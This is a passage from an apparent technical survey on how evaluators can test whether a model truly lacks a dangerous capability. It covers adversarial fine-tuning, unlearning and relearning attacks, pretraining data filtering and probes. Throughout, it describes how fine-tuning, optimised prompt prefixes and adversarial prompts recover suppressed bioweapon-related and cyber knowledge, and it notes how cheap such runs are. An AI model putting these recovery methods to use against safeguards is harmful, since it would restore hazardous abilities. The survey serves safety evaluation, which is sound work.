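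Thinking Machines Lab concluded that releasing Inkling was unlikely to add material risk beyond that of existing open models. This may be a sensible basis for a release, but it does not establish that Inkling can't do something dangerous. A model with a dangerous capability can add no risk if other models already have that capability. Wallace and colleagues warn that a series of releases, each only slightly more capable than the last, could reach a dangerous level without any single release standing out.

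Tse and colleagues, of the Chinese safety organisation Concordia AI and the developer Z.AI, go further than current practice. Their November 2026 framework treats worst-case testing under adversarial fine-tuning as a necessary step before any open-weight release. They argue that the test should match the best-equipped attacker, because one well-equipped team can make a modification that most users could not and publish the result for everyone else to download. Safeguards that survive thousands of steps of fine-tuning may not stop even a modest attacker, since Casper and colleagues note that such a run can take minutes and cost tens of dollars.

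Some developers now also delay releasing model weights. Z.AI's GLM-5.3 went first to vetted security partners, then to a wider group through an API, and finally to the public as a download. In November, Thinking Machines Lab's *Introducing Inkling 2 Small* (2026) announced that the weights would stay closed until outside testing was complete, although customers could already fine-tune the model on the company's service. Delay gives testers more time, but it yields evidence about the model only if they use that time to alter it.

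Tests of closed models involve milder alterations. SecureBio's *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026) covers an unreleased variant of OpenAI's flagship model without its biological safeguards. Testing such a variant keeps refusals from hiding an ability, as the first stage of the gpt-oss work did, but does not show what further training in biology would add.

### Gains after release

An evaluator tests a model with the prompts, tools and software available at the time. Even if the weights never change afterwards, people learn how to prompt the model, connect it to better tools, and write scaffolding, which is software that breaks a long task into steps, keeps notes and checks the results. OpenAI says its capture-the-flag scores are probably lower bounds for this reason.

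OpenAI's own figures for gpt-oss-120b suggest how much a model's performance depends on things outside its weights. On the 2025 AIME, a mathematics competition, the model scored 50.4% with short reasoning and no tools, and 97.9% with long reasoning and tools. Both settings were available on the day of release, so the gain did not come from later work, but an evaluator who used only the first would have underestimated the model's best score on this test by nearly half.

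Wallace and colleagues looked for further gains of this kind and found few. In biology, choosing the most common of many answers did not help. In cybersecurity, having the model choose among several possible next actions added no more than four points. Repeated attempts helped more. By extending a fitted curve, they estimated that 367 attempts per challenge would solve 75% of the professional challenges. That many attempts is feasible when searching published code for flaws, but would probably expose someone trying to stay unnoticed on a live system. These results cover the methods of mid-2025, so they are weak evidence about methods invented since.

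There is no settled figure for the size of the later gains. Casper and colleagues say that such "capability overhangs" are not well understood for open-weight models. Tse and colleagues recommend treating an open-weight model as dangerous at a lower measured score than a closed one, but they leave how much lower to judgement.

An evaluator can roughly estimate the gain from improved tools and scaffolding by rerunning an older model with today's best and comparing the result with its score at release. The gain is better expressed as a multiple of the odds of success than in percentage points, because a score near 100% has little room to rise. On the AIME, tools added 22.5 points to gpt-oss-120b's score with short reasoning and only 5.4 with long reasoning, but multiplied the odds of success by 2.6 and 3.8 respectively, which are much closer.

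Suppose a developer treats 50% on some test as the danger level, and a new model scores 20%, which is odds of 1 to 4. If later improvements have tripled the odds for earlier models, the developer should plan for 43%. If they have quadrupled the odds, it should plan for 50%, which is the danger level. The multiple has to come from similar tasks, because on GPQA, a set of hard science questions, the same tools multiplied the odds by only 1.05.

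This method fails when the score is zero, because any multiple of zero is zero. The evaluator then has to start from the upper bound on the success rate. OpenAI ran 30 trials of each simulated network attack and counted a task as solved if any of 12 attempts succeeded. Thirty failures are compatible, at 95% confidence, with a success rate of 9.5% per attempt, and at that rate at least one of 12 attempts would succeed about 70% of the time. The evaluator would then add a margin for later gains.

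The developer of a closed model can accept a smaller margin than the developer of an open-weight one, because it can retest the model when better tools appear and restrict it if the score has risen.

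## Telling recovered knowledge from newly taught knowledge

When a model produces something only after fine-tuning, the training may have recovered knowledge that was already in the weights, or it may have taught the model something new. Only recovery refutes a claim that the knowledge was absent. For example, Che and colleagues restored most of their models' biology scores by training on biology papers, but those papers might have contained some of the answers.

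In some cases, it is fairly clear that fine-tuning recovered knowledge rather than taught it. *Existing Large Language Model Unlearning Evaluations Are Inconclusive* (Feng, Xu and colleagues, 2025) cites an experiment on a model that scored 29.9% on WMDP-Bio after unlearning. Fine-tuning on five samples of text that the model was supposed to keep raised the score to 62.4%, close to the 64.4% it had before unlearning. Five such samples can hardly contain the answers to more than a thousand questions.

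Other cases are harder to interpret. Feng and colleagues fine-tuned Phi-1.5, a small model, on multiple-choice versions of some questions from TOFU, a set of questions about 200 invented authors. Phi-1.5 was released before TOFU was written, so it could not have known anything about these authors, yet its accuracy on the other questions rose significantly. The researchers attribute this to spurious correlations in the questions. For instance, if right answers tend to be worded differently from wrong ones, a model can learn to spot them without knowing any facts.

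Prompts can also carry information. One well-known attack on unlearned models puts the same 100 optimised tokens in front of every question. Feng and colleagues calculate that 100 tokens can encode about 1,500 bits, slightly more than the 1,430 or so needed to store enough answers for the attack's score of 55%. This shows only that the answers would fit in the prefix, not that the prefix contains them. To test whether a prefix can carry answers, they trained a model on the exam questions until it had memorised them, optimised a prefix on that model, and gave the prefix to the original model, whose score rose from 39.9% to 53.8%. The prefix may have carried answers to the original model or just made it better at multiple choice.

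### What removal would mean

Deeb and Roger (2024), in *Do Unlearning Methods Remove Information from Language Model Weights?*, define removal by imagining that a fact were different. The World Health Organization was founded in 1948, but it could easily have been founded in 1949. A model trained on text giving 1949 would have had different weights. If unlearning has removed the fact, the weights after unlearning should not differ predictably between the two cases.

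Let Y be the answer, θ the weights after training and U the unlearning method. Removal is complete if and only if

I(U(θ), Y) = 0

where I is mutual information, which measures in bits how much one quantity reveals about another. The definition covers only answers that nobody could work out from other knowledge. A model with no information about the WHO could still infer that it is less than a million years old.

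Nobody can calculate this quantity for a real model, because that would mean retraining it many times on altered histories. But correct answers give a lower bound. If 1948 and 1949 were equally likely beforehand, and someone can read the right year out of the weights 90% of the time, the weights hold at least

1 + 0.9 log₂ 0.9 + 0.1 log₂ 0.1 ≈ 0.53 bits

out of a possible 1. Wrong answers give no upper bound, since a better method might have extracted the year.

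### Retraining on independent facts

To apply the definition, Deeb and Roger collected facts that cannot be guessed from one another, such as the dates of unrelated twentieth-century events. They ran unlearning on all the facts, retrained the model on 628 of them, and tested it on the other 157. Retraining can undo a general tendency to withhold such facts, but it cannot teach the model the 157 answers if the facts are independent.

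They did this mainly with Llama 3 8B and three unlearning methods. Gradient difference trains the model to give the forgotten text a lower probability while preserving other text. RMU scrambles the model's internal activations when it reads the forgotten text. The third method trains the model on wrong answers. Deeb and Roger chose settings that cost the model no more than 5% of its accuracy on material it was supposed to keep, and they measured

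Recovery rate = accuracy of the unlearned model after retraining / accuracy of the original model after the same retraining

For facts learned in pretraining, the rate was above 88% with every method. These facts included historical dates, general exam questions and a version of WMDP without overlapping questions. The rate somewhat overstates recovery because it does not subtract correct guesses. If the original model scores 70% on four-option questions, a rate of 88% means retraining closed about 81% of the gap between guessing and the original score.

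Deeb and Roger also built a positive control. They trained random birthdays into the first half of a model's layers until it reached 98% accuracy, then froze those layers and ran unlearning only on the second half. The birthdays therefore still had to be in the weights. Unlearning cut accuracy to 35%, and retraining on other birthdays brought it back to 83%.

### Facts added by fine-tuning

Whether historical dates are independent of one another is a matter of judgement, but randomly generated birthdays are independent by construction. Deeb and Roger took a model that had never been trained on the birthdays and trained it on some of them. Its best accuracy on the held-out birthdays was 31.2%, compared with 25% for guessing, and picking the best of many training runs could account for much of the difference.

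The main test required teaching the model the birthdays by fine-tuning before running unlearning. Retraining recovered most of the birthdays after RMU, but the recovery rate was below 35% for the other two methods. A model that had never seen the birthdays would have a rate of at least 31%, since the original model cannot score above 100%. By this test, the two methods came close to removing the birthdays, but neither came close to removing facts learned in pretraining.

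Deeb and Roger suspect that fine-tuning makes fairly superficial changes, which are easy to reverse. A fact from pretraining has usually appeared in many documents and wordings, so its traces may also be more spread out. They tested only one set of fine-tuned facts and leave the question open. But many unlearning studies first teach the model invented facts, and these results suggest that such studies can make unlearning look more thorough than it would be for pretrained knowledge.

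### Why relearning speed needs a reference

A simpler test is to fine-tune the unlearned model on the forgotten material and count the steps it takes to relearn it. Fast relearning seems to suggest that the model never lost the knowledge, but we can't tell whether 50 steps is fast without knowing how many steps a model needs to learn material it has never seen.

A retrained reference, which is a comparable model trained without the material, shows how quickly a model learns that material for the first time. *UNO* (Mandal and Gottwald, 2025) compared unlearned image generators with such references. The unlearned model regained a forgotten handwritten digit more slowly than the reference learned it. With photographs of faces, the unlearned model was faster than the reference, so it still held some of the forgotten information.

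Mandal and Gottwald take the slower relearning as a sign of success. It might also mean that unlearning overshot and left the model resistant to learning that digit. *Unlearning as Distribution Restoration* (2026) reports such overshooting in language models. It compares methods that lower the probability of the forgotten text with methods that try to restore the outputs the model would otherwise have had. On TOFU, the first group's outputs diverged from those of a retrained reference model by 0.7 to 1.2, and the second group's by about 0.1, where zero means identical outputs.

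The reference can also show that an apparent recovery is not real. *Source-Free Class Relearning* (Dehghani, Piantanida and Shateri, 2026) studied image classifiers, which sort pictures into classes and do not generate them. Its procedure uses no pictures. It feeds random vectors to the classifier's last layer, picks those the layer classifies with least confidence, labels them as the forgotten class, and retrains only that layer. The table gives results for CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes, averaged over the choice of forgotten class.

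| Model | Accuracy on the forgotten class before | Accuracy after relearning | Highest excess score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Never trained on the class | 0.0% | 32.7% | – |
| Finetune | 0.0% | 32.0% | +0.18 |
| SCRUB | 0.0% | 33.2% | +0.12 |
| DELETE | 0.0% | 95.2% | +0.75 |
| Bad Teacher | 1.1% | 96.2% | +0.77 |

Models that had never seen a class came to recognise about a third of its pictures, and 46.7% on CIFAR-100, which has a hundred classes. This is probably because features learned from other classes are general enough to distinguish unfamiliar pictures, so the classifier only needs a new label for them. Without the first row, a reader might have concluded that Finetune and SCRUB left a third of the knowledge in place.

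Dehghani and colleagues build the comparison into their score. The relearning score is the harmonic mean of the accuracy gained on the forgotten class and one minus the accuracy lost on the other classes. The excess score is the relearning score minus the reference's relearning score for the same class. They count only a positive excess as good evidence that something specific to the class survived. Small positive values need caution because the table gives the highest excess among ten classes, and the highest of ten noisy differences will usually be above zero. On average, Finetune recovered no more than the reference did.

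The baseline also depends on the test. When Dehghani and colleagues removed five CIFAR-100 classes at once, the same procedure recovered nothing from the reference. Generators probably have a lower baseline than classifiers, since writing out a date or drawing an object takes more detail than telling it apart from other things, but an evaluator still has to measure it.

### Which text revives forgotten answers

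Recovery also depends on the text used for fine-tuning. The unlearning benchmark *BLUR* (2025) found that text closely related to the forgotten subject revived more of the lost knowledge than loosely related text did, and that even the filler text "Lorem ipsum" helped slightly. In *Rethinking Benign Relearning*, Yoon, Hong and colleagues (2026) reran these experiments and found that the sets of text differed in size, so the models had trained for different numbers of steps. With equal training, and with each run scored at its best point, most of the advantage of related text disappeared.

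They then tested whether fine-tuning revives more unlearned knowledge when its questions match the test questions in topic or in wording. They made a model trained on TOFU unlearn ten of the invented authors, fine-tuned it, and checked whether it could again give those authors' full names. One set of fine-tuning questions asked for other facts about the same ten authors, such as their birthplaces. The other set used the same wording as the test but asked for the full names of different authors. The second set revived far more names. After 50 unlearning steps with one method, fine-tuning on questions about the same authors revived none, while a few steps on the similarly worded questions brought names back.

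This is good evidence that the forgotten names were recovered rather than newly taught, because the similarly worded questions did not contain them. The questions about the same authors, which did contain the names, failed to recover them.

Yoon and colleagues explain the result by separating the stock phrasing of an answer ("The full name of the author is") from the name that follows. Unlearning suppressed the phrasing more than the name, and once fine-tuning restored the phrasing, the name came back too. When they reworded the questions in many ways before unlearning, unlearning suppressed the phrasing and the names about equally, and the names no longer returned after 50 steps of it.

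Their main experiment used facts added by fine-tuning, so its results may not fully apply to pretrained knowledge. Feng and colleagues did find something similar for WMDP-Bio, where relearning tended to need fewer examples when the examples matched the format of the unlearning data. An evaluator who fine-tunes on text about the right subject but in a different format can therefore miss knowledge that text in the matching format would recover.

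### Unlearning that resists retraining

Xiao, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Robust LLM Unlearning Against Relearning Attacks*, tried to design unlearning that would survive Deeb and Roger's test. They found that a few directions account for most of the variation in a model's internal activations across the text to be forgotten, and that ordinary unlearning mainly changes the activations along those directions. Retraining often reverses more than 90% of that change. Their method removes these directions from the calculation, so unlearning has to act along the many minor ones.

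On the cybersecurity part of WMDP, the original Llama-3.1-8B scored 57.6%. Unlearning with RMU lowered the score to 28.7%, and retraining on independent facts raised it to 54.6%. With the new method added to two existing techniques, the model scored 25.9% after unlearning and 31.6% after retraining. On the biology part, the same combination scored 22.8% after unlearning and 26.4% after retraining, which is about what guessing would give. The score on a broad exam of general knowledge fell only slightly, from 65.1% to about 64.6%.

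These are much better results than Deeb and Roger found, but they do not establish removal. Xiao and colleagues derive an approximate formula for the share of a change that retraining reverses along a given direction:

Share reversed ≈ 1 − exp(−c σ² T)

Here σ² is the variation along that direction, T is the number of retraining steps and c is a constant. When σ² is small, reversal takes many more steps, but under this formula it eventually happens. They argue separately that the retraining signal along minor directions is too inconsistent to reverse the change reliably, even in the long run. Both arguments concern how hard the knowledge is to recover, and knowledge that is hard to recover can still be in the weights. They did not test whether clever prompting or compressing the weights would recover it.

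### Erased objects in image generators

Similar questions arise when developers erase a concept from an image generator. In *Memory Self-Regeneration*, Polowczyk, Polowczyk and colleagues (2025) tried to restore parachutes, churches or garbage trucks to versions of Stable Diffusion 1.4 from which various methods had erased them. They generated variations on a few pictures of the erased object and trained a small set of added weights on the results. Their recovery score is the share of the lost ability that returns, so 100% means that the model draws the object as reliably as it did before the erasure.

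For parachutes, the score was 81% with an erasure method called ESD and 92% with another called FMN, but only 4% with AdvUnlearn and 0% with SH. The high scores could reflect recovered or newly taught knowledge, because the training pictures showed parachutes, which the model was supposed to have forgotten. The study does not compare these scores with those of a model that had never seen a parachute. The differences between methods are more informative, because every model received the same kind of training and some scored far higher after it.

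Polowczyk and colleagues ran one experiment closer to retraining on independent facts. They took models with nudity erased and trained them on nude pictures of one sex only, and the models regained the ability to generate nudes of the other sex as well. This suggests the models were drawing on something they already had. It is weaker evidence than the birthdays, because a model that knows what clothed men and women look like could partly work out what one sex looks like nude from nude pictures of the other.

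The low scores are ambiguous too. For the models with nudity erased, the study also reports FID, which measures how far generated pictures of ordinary scenes are from real ones. SH had a recovery score of 0%, but its FID was 129, compared with 17 for the original model, so it had lost much of its ability to draw anything. AdvUnlearn had a recovery score of 18% and an FID of 19, which looks more like real erasure. But when Polowczyk and colleagues combined the retraining with a search for adversarial prompts, AdvUnlearn produced the erased content for 62% of the test prompts, compared with 22% for the search alone.

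### What a failed recovery shows

If an attempt at recovery fails, the knowledge may be gone, the model may have become hard to train, or the model may be broken. Ataee and Triantafillou (2026), in *LLM Unlearning Evaluation with TRIAGE*, show that damage can easily be mistaken for forgetting. They applied a range of unlearning methods to Llama-3.1-8B, then fine-tuned the resulting models to recover the WMDP answers. Models that still worked regained 6 to 30 percentage points. Models that unlearning had broken regained at most 1.2 points, so on this test alone they looked the most secure. A third group also regained almost nothing, because unlearning had barely changed them and they had little to regain.

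Damage is the easiest explanation to check. An evaluator can measure perplexity, which rises as a model gives real text a lower probability. On ordinary encyclopaedia text, RMU left perplexity unchanged, while the methods that badly damaged the model raised it a hundredfold or more. The evaluator can also test neighbouring knowledge that the model was meant to keep, such as college biology. After RMU, the model lost 48% of its accuracy on questions about the target knowledge and 28% on neighbouring questions. After gradient ascent, which trains the model to give the target text a lower probability, it lost 55% and 57%, so that method did not selectively remove the target knowledge.

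Checking whether a model has become hard to train takes more work. Deeb and Roger tested a model designed to resist fine-tuning, and by trying a wide range of training settings, they recovered as much accuracy as they got from fine-tuning the original model. If a model cannot learn the 628 facts used for retraining, its failure on the other 157 is weak evidence about whether those facts are in the weights. Another check is to teach the model being tested and the original some newly invented facts in the same format and compare their progress. If the tested model progresses normally, it is unlikely to be resistant to training in general, although it could still resist training on the forgotten subject.

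A model can pass all these checks and still hold the knowledge. Deeb and Roger point out that if unlearning hid each fact in a different part of the model, retraining on some facts might not bring back the rest. Their test also does not work for skills such as programming, which are hard to divide into independent pieces. A retrained reference would help in both cases, but for a large language model it requires a second pretraining run, and people use unlearning mainly to avoid that cost.

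## Evidence from what was left out of training

Developers who control pretraining can avoid some of these problems by leaving the material out from the start, since a model that never met a text in training cannot have memorised it. According to *Position* (2026), a paper on alignment methods as tools for censors, a model cannot generate information absent from pretraining unless later training or the prompt supplies it. This argument from history does not depend on how hard anyone searched for the output, so it suits claims that something is absent from the weights. It has three premises:

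- The filter removed all the material.
- The remaining text does not imply it.
- Later training did not add it.

### The Deep Ignorance experiment

In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) trained language models from scratch with and without documents related to WMDP-Bio, the multiple-choice test from earlier sections. Each model had 6.9 billion parameters and trained on 500 billion tokens of web text, then 50 billion tokens of a mix with more scientific papers and practice questions. Because the models shared a design and an amount of training, the unfiltered one served as a positive control and the filtered ones as retrained references.

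The filter had two stages. The first flagged documents that contained at least two terms from a blocklist of 6,178 technical terms, which a language model had extracted from papers in the WMDP collection. All other documents went straight into training. In the second stage, a small classifier decided which flagged documents to drop. The "strong" filter skipped the classifier and dropped everything flagged, which was 8.42% of the web documents and 9.36% of the final mix. The "weak" filter treated the web documents the same way but used the classifier on the final mix, dropping 4.96% of it.

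The table shows the percentage of WMDP-Bio questions that each model got right. Guessing would give 25%.

| Model | All questions | 405 questions with guessable answers | Other 868 questions | No choices shown |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unfiltered | 52.8 | 73.3 | 43.2 | 36.3 |
| Weak filter | 41.2 | 56.8 | 33.9 | 26.8 |
| Strong filter | 39.9 | 49.1 | 34.7 | 24.4 |

The filters did little harm elsewhere. On MMLU, a broad exam of general knowledge, the unfiltered model scored 44.9%, the weakly filtered one 44.8% and the strongly filtered one 43.2%.

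### Why the multiple-choice scores misled

The first column is a poor measure of whether the filters worked, because someone who always picks the longest answer gets 46% on this test without reading the questions. Both filtered models scored about 40%, which would otherwise suggest that the filters only half worked. O'Brien and colleagues also gave three other language models the answer choices without the questions, and those models scored between 50% and 55%. All three were right on 405 of the 1,273 questions, whereas three independent guessers would all be right on about 20. Those 405 questions mostly measure skill at spotting right answers from the choices alone, so the researchers set them aside.

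They then tested the models without showing the choices. For each question, they computed the probability the model gave to each of the four answers separately, adjusted for length, and took the most probable one as its response. The filtered models scored close to chance, which is 25%. But this version is harder, and even the unfiltered model got only 36.3%, so a model with a little knowledge could also score near chance. With 1,076 questions, the standard error is about 1.3 points, so the strongly filtered model could still have up to about a fifth of the unfiltered model's margin over guessing.

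Another explanation for the low scores is that the filter removed practice at multiple-choice questions along with the biology. To check this, the researchers trained the unfiltered and weakly filtered models on about 99,000 more multiple-choice documents that had been screened with the blocklist. Both gained about two points, so the gap remained.

One failed experiment gives another reason to distrust the scores. O'Brien and colleagues had a language model rewrite the WMDP papers with false information and trained filtered models on the result, hoping to suppress the knowledge further. Scores often went up instead, and the researchers suspect that the biological vocabulary helped the models use shortcuts in the test.

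### Fine-tuning the filtered models

O'Brien and colleagues next fine-tuned the models on the WMDP papers, for up to 10,000 steps and 305 million tokens. They found the filtered models more than ten times as resistant as models with the best safeguards added after training. But this fine-tuning teaches the material that the filter removed, so it is a poor test of whether the models lacked that knowledge beforehand.

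Fine-tuning on encyclopaedia articles unrelated to biology was the more useful test of whether the knowledge was absent. As in the last section, harmless text restored suppressed knowledge in unlearned models, this time ones protected by representation rerouting, which O'Brien and colleagues call circuit breaking. The filtered models' scores did not change, as we would expect if they had no such knowledge to restore.

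*The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models* (Maiwald, McNeill and colleagues, 2026) estimates that a fine-tuning run of 10,000 steps costs about $50, assuming that the attacker already has suitable text. Getting the text may be the greater obstacle, since the WMDP datasets and tests cost over $200,000 to make.

### Information in the prompt

A model can also use information from its prompt that it never learned in training. O'Brien and colleagues had a language model write 1,000 questions based on the abstracts of WMDP papers. The filtered models answered well when the prompt included the relevant abstract. Adding representation rerouting prevented this, because it disrupts the model's handling of such text. But no defence or combination of defences worked when the researchers fine-tuned the model before supplying the abstract.

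O'Brien and colleagues note that a person with a search tool could find the same documents without the model, which limits how much the model adds. The model could still help someone who has the documents but does not understand them. A claim based on training history therefore has to exclude search tools and supplied documents, as the example in the first section did for a novel.

### What filters miss

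On a labelled test set, the blocklist caught 98% of the relevant documents, and 44% of the documents it flagged were relevant. The 98% is probably too high. The relevant documents in the test set were scientific papers, rewritten versions of those papers, and web pages, and the researchers took the web pages from ones the blocklist had already flagged. The test set therefore could not have included a relevant web page that used none of the blocklist's terms.

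At its stricter setting, the classifier flagged 0.94% of the 410 million web documents. If that was the true share of relevant documents, the blocklist missed about 70,000 of them, even with a miss rate of only 2%.

Whether such leftovers matter depends on how much a model can learn from a little text. Rathi and Radford (2026), in *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, recall that OpenAI trained GPT-2 on English documents with occasional snippets of French, and people could get basic French out of it. In their own experiments, they added errors to the labels of a fairly accurate filter, and even a small increase in the error rate made the filtering much less effective. A developer can compensate by filtering more aggressively, but the model then loses more of what it was supposed to learn. A few missed copies may matter less when the aim is to exclude a single passage. A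 later section covers formal limits on the influence of one training item.

### Filtering tokens and removing modules

Rathi and Radford address stray snippets by filtering individual tokens and keeping the rest of the document. A classifier marks the tokens related to an unwanted subject. The training program ignores these tokens when it adjusts the weights and, in one version, also replaces them with a blank marker. They used medicine as a harmless stand-in and trained models with up to 1.8 billion parameters.

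The researchers measured the effect by loss, which is higher when a model predicts a text less accurately. Their largest model trained with medical tokens blanked out predicted medical papers only as well as an unfiltered model trained with about one seven-thousandth of the computation. When they filtered out whole documents instead, the result matched an unfiltered model trained with one thirtieth of the computation. The filtered models scored around chance on two medical exams.

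Estimates of how much fine-tuning it takes to undo filtering vary by a factor of hundreds. In *DETER*, Glarou and Jaggi (2026) also removed medicine from the training data of models with up to a billion parameters, then counted the tokens of medical papers needed to bring each model's loss down to that of an unfiltered one. The largest model needed 100,000 tokens after document filtering and 230,000 after token filtering. In *Beyond Data Filtering*, by Shilov, Cloud and colleagues (2025), a much smaller model trained on Wikipedia without its biology articles needed 85 million.

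The choice of baseline probably explains much of the difference. Shilov and colleagues' unfiltered model had trained on the same kind of biology articles they tested it on, so the filtered model had a lot to catch up on. Glarou and Jaggi's unfiltered model had trained on educational web pages, so a filtered model could catch up partly by learning how medical papers are written. A hundred thousand tokens, about the length of a novel, is too little text to learn medicine from.

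Glarou and Jaggi raised the figure to 2.09 million tokens by periodically training the model to get worse at predicting some of the removed documents. This makes it harder to teach the model the subject, but the developer can no longer say that the model was never trained on those documents.

Another group of methods trains on everything and confines the unwanted knowledge to parts of the network that the developer can delete. *Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control* (Roland, Cubuktepe and colleagues, 2026) adds a small module to each layer for every restricted subject. Text on that subject always trains its module, and the developer removes the modules before release. In models of up to 5 billion parameters, this worked about as well as filtering.

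When half of the training data had no labels, deleting modules removed more knowledge than filtering the data. The filtered models trained on all the unlabelled text and predicted the restricted subjects as well as an unfiltered model that had completed 85% of its training. For models with deleted modules, the figure was 60%. Roland and colleagues think that once a module specialises in a subject, it also stores most of what the model learns about that subject from unlabelled text. Shilov and colleagues measured a similar effect when they removed Spanish from a bilingual model. The model saw 144 million unlabelled Spanish tokens, but after the deletion it retained about as much Spanish as an ordinary model would learn from one million.

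Training history cannot show that these models lack the knowledge either, because in Roland and colleagues' main experiment on real text, about half of the batches on restricted subjects also updated the shared part of the network. Evidence that the knowledge is gone has to come from tests run after the deletion.

Several of these studies found that filtering has more effect on larger models. Roland and colleagues suggest that a small model improves on any subject mainly by learning general features of language, which it can learn from other text, while a large model gains more from text on the subject. The leading models are far larger than any in these experiments, and Rathi and Radford warn that the trend could reverse if very capable models can learn from the few samples that the filter misses.

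### What later training adds

Models trained only on old books are a good test of whether material gets in by another route, because they should contain no information about later events. *A Language Model from 1913* (Luo, Shinnick and colleagues, 2026) describes a 7.24-billion-parameter model trained on English text from 1700 to 1913. The paper also describes leaks in earlier models of this kind. One trained on London texts from 1800 to 1875 sometimes wrote "Digitized by Google". Another, with a cutoff of 1930, correctly named the person who was US president in 1936.

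Some leaks come from library stamps, catalogue entries and editors' notes in the scanned books. Others come from instruction tuning, the later training that teaches a model to answer requests, because modern people or models usually write the examples. Luo and colleagues accepted an example answer only if every word in it came from a passage written before 1913 or from a short list of words like "the" and "this".

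Luo and colleagues then measured the probability the model assigned to descriptions of historical events. It assigned lower probabilities to events after its cutoff, while those from Llama-3.1-8B, a modern model, changed little across the centuries. This is good evidence that the cutoff worked overall, but an average over many events could hide a few leaked facts, and Luo and colleagues say that removing every leak remains difficult. A commercial model's developer has the same problem with every dataset it adds after pretraining.

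### Facts and skills

Even if a filter removes every relevant text, a model may be able to work out what those texts would have taught it. This is hardly possible for arbitrary facts, such as the random birthdays in the last section or the name of the president in 1936. It is more feasible for skills, because they draw on patterns that appear throughout the training data.

Maiwald and colleagues removed all viral proteins from the training data of some protein language models, which learn to fill in missing parts of a protein's sequence. They then tested how well these filtered models and unfiltered ones predicted the effects of mutations in viral proteins. As the unfiltered models grew from 8 million to 3 billion parameters, the correlation between their predictions and laboratory results rose by 0.196. For the filtered models it rose by 0.071, or 36% as much (95% interval 13% to 60%). The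 filtered models' improvement must have come from patterns that viral proteins share with other proteins.

O'Brien and colleagues suspect a similar divide in language models. Filtering seems to work for precise scientific knowledge, which comes from a small set of documents, but other groups found that filtering out toxic text did not reliably prevent toxic behaviour. Rathi and Radford add that their classifier identifies text *about* a subject, which may not be the text that makes a model good at it.

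The line between facts and skills is not always clear for exact texts. *Language Models May Verbatim Complete Text They Were Not Explicitly Trained On* (2025) defines whether a text was in the training data by whether the two share runs of n tokens. If n is the length of the whole text, only a complete copy counts. A developer could then truthfully say that a passage was not in the data even if most of its sentences were. A claim that a text was left out should state what overlap the developer checked for.

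Image generators routinely combine things they have only seen apart. *Do Diffusion Models Learn to Generalize Basic Visual Skills?* (2026) listed every combination of a set of visual properties and trained models on only some of them. Each property value appeared in training at least once, so the withheld images tested new combinations, not new values. With the total number of images fixed, models did better on the withheld combinations if they had trained on more combinations with fewer images of each. *When Do Diffusion Models learn to Generate Multiple Objects?* (2026) uses a related design. It arranges the combinations of two properties, such as colour and number of objects, in a grid and withholds zero, one, three, five or eight of the grid's diagonals.

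Withholding one combination is therefore weak evidence that a model cannot produce it if the model has trained on many others. A model trained on red, blue and green cubes, spheres and cones in every pairing except blue cubes may well manage a blue cube. A developer arguing from the training data that it cannot would have to withhold one of the ingredients, such as all blue objects or all cubes, or withhold so many combinations that the model never learns to combine color and shape.

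Combining models widens the range of outputs further. *Mechanisms of Projective Composition of Diffusion Models* (2025) describes generators that had each learned to draw a single object at a given place. The researchers added together the adjustments that the generators make at each step and produced pictures with several objects in chosen places. None of the generators had seen such pictures in training, so examining each model's training history separately would not have ruled them out.

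## What probes and feature maps show about absence

An evaluator who cannot be sure what a model's training data contained can look for the material inside the trained model. Each layer of a language model passes a vector of activations to the next. Researchers can train a probe to detect one specific piece of information in these vectors, or try to list everything the vectors represent.

### How a probe works

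A probe is a small classifier that predicts some property from a model's activations. *Probing Classifiers* (Belinkov, 2021) describes the procedure. Researchers run the model on many texts, record the activations at one layer, and label each text with the property of interest, such as whether a statement is true. They then train the probe to predict the labels, leaving the model unchanged, and test it on new texts.

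A high probe score means that the activations carry information that predicts the property, but the model may not use that information. *Interpretability Dreams* (Olah, 2023) gives the example of an image classifier that detects snouts, fur and eyes in one layer and combines them into a dog's head in the next. Because a linear probe takes a weighted sum of the activations, it would find a "dog detector" in the earlier layer, before the model has combined the parts.

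The probe may also have learned the answers itself. Belinkov describes a check called a control task, in which researchers give each word a random label. A probe can predict these labels only by memorising which word got which one. The check yields a measure called selectivity:

Selectivity = accuracy on the real task − accuracy on the control task

If a probe identifies parts of speech with 90% accuracy but also reaches 85% when trained on random labels, memorisation could account for most of its score. The gap between the two accuracies, called selectivity, tends to be large for linear probes and small for more complex ones.

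It is also useful to compare probe results with those from a model that has random weights. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (2026), a survey, describes probes on a model trained on chess games. Even when random weights replaced the trained ones, the probes scored 0.89 out of 1 at predicting whether a player could still castle. A probe can partly guess this from the move number.

These checks keep down the chance that a probe finds information the model lacks, called q0 in the earlier discussion of failed searches. A claim of absence depends much more on q1, the chance that the probe finds the information when the model has it.

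### What a low score leaves open

A model may represent a property in a form that a probe cannot read, so a low probe score does not show that the property is absent, although early probing studies often interpreted it that way. Suppose that a layer holds two independent numbers, each equally likely to be 1 or −1, and the property is whether they differ. For every input, a standard linear probe's best prediction is a 50% chance that they differ, whereas a probe that can multiply the two numbers is always right.

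Usable information is the number of bits by which the activations reduce uncertainty about a property for the best probe of a given kind. In the example, the activations hold one bit about the property. A probe that can multiply can use the whole bit, but a linear probe can use none of it.

*A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (Lee, Canby and colleagues, 2026) describes a similar case in a network trained on games of Othello. Linear probes identified whether a stone was black or white with only 62–75% accuracy, but identified whether it belonged to the player about to move with 99% accuracy. A stone's colour depends on who owns it and whose turn it is, just as the property in the example depends on two numbers. Someone who had probed only for colour could have concluded that the network represented the board poorly.

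Using a more powerful probe only partly solves the problem. Belinkov reports an argument for using the most complex probe available, because it gives the best estimate of the total information in the activations. But early layers preserve most of the prompt, so a powerful enough probe could work out almost anything that follows from the prompt, whether or not the model does. A low score is therefore evidence only about what a certain kind of probe could extract from certain activations.

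Information may also be in the weights without appearing in the activations a probe reads. Deeb and Roger give the example of models trained with RMU, an unlearning method. Probes on these models score low, yet adversarial prompts can still elicit the knowledge, and retraining on independent facts recovered most of it. RMU scrambles the activations but leaves much of the knowledge in the weights, so there is probably little for a probe to detect at the affected layers.

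RMU models are a good positive control for inspection, but probes do badly on them. If a developer has used a method like RMU, a low probe score is about equally likely whether the model has the capability or lacks it, so its likelihood ratio is close to 1.

### Answers that a model ranks first but never gives

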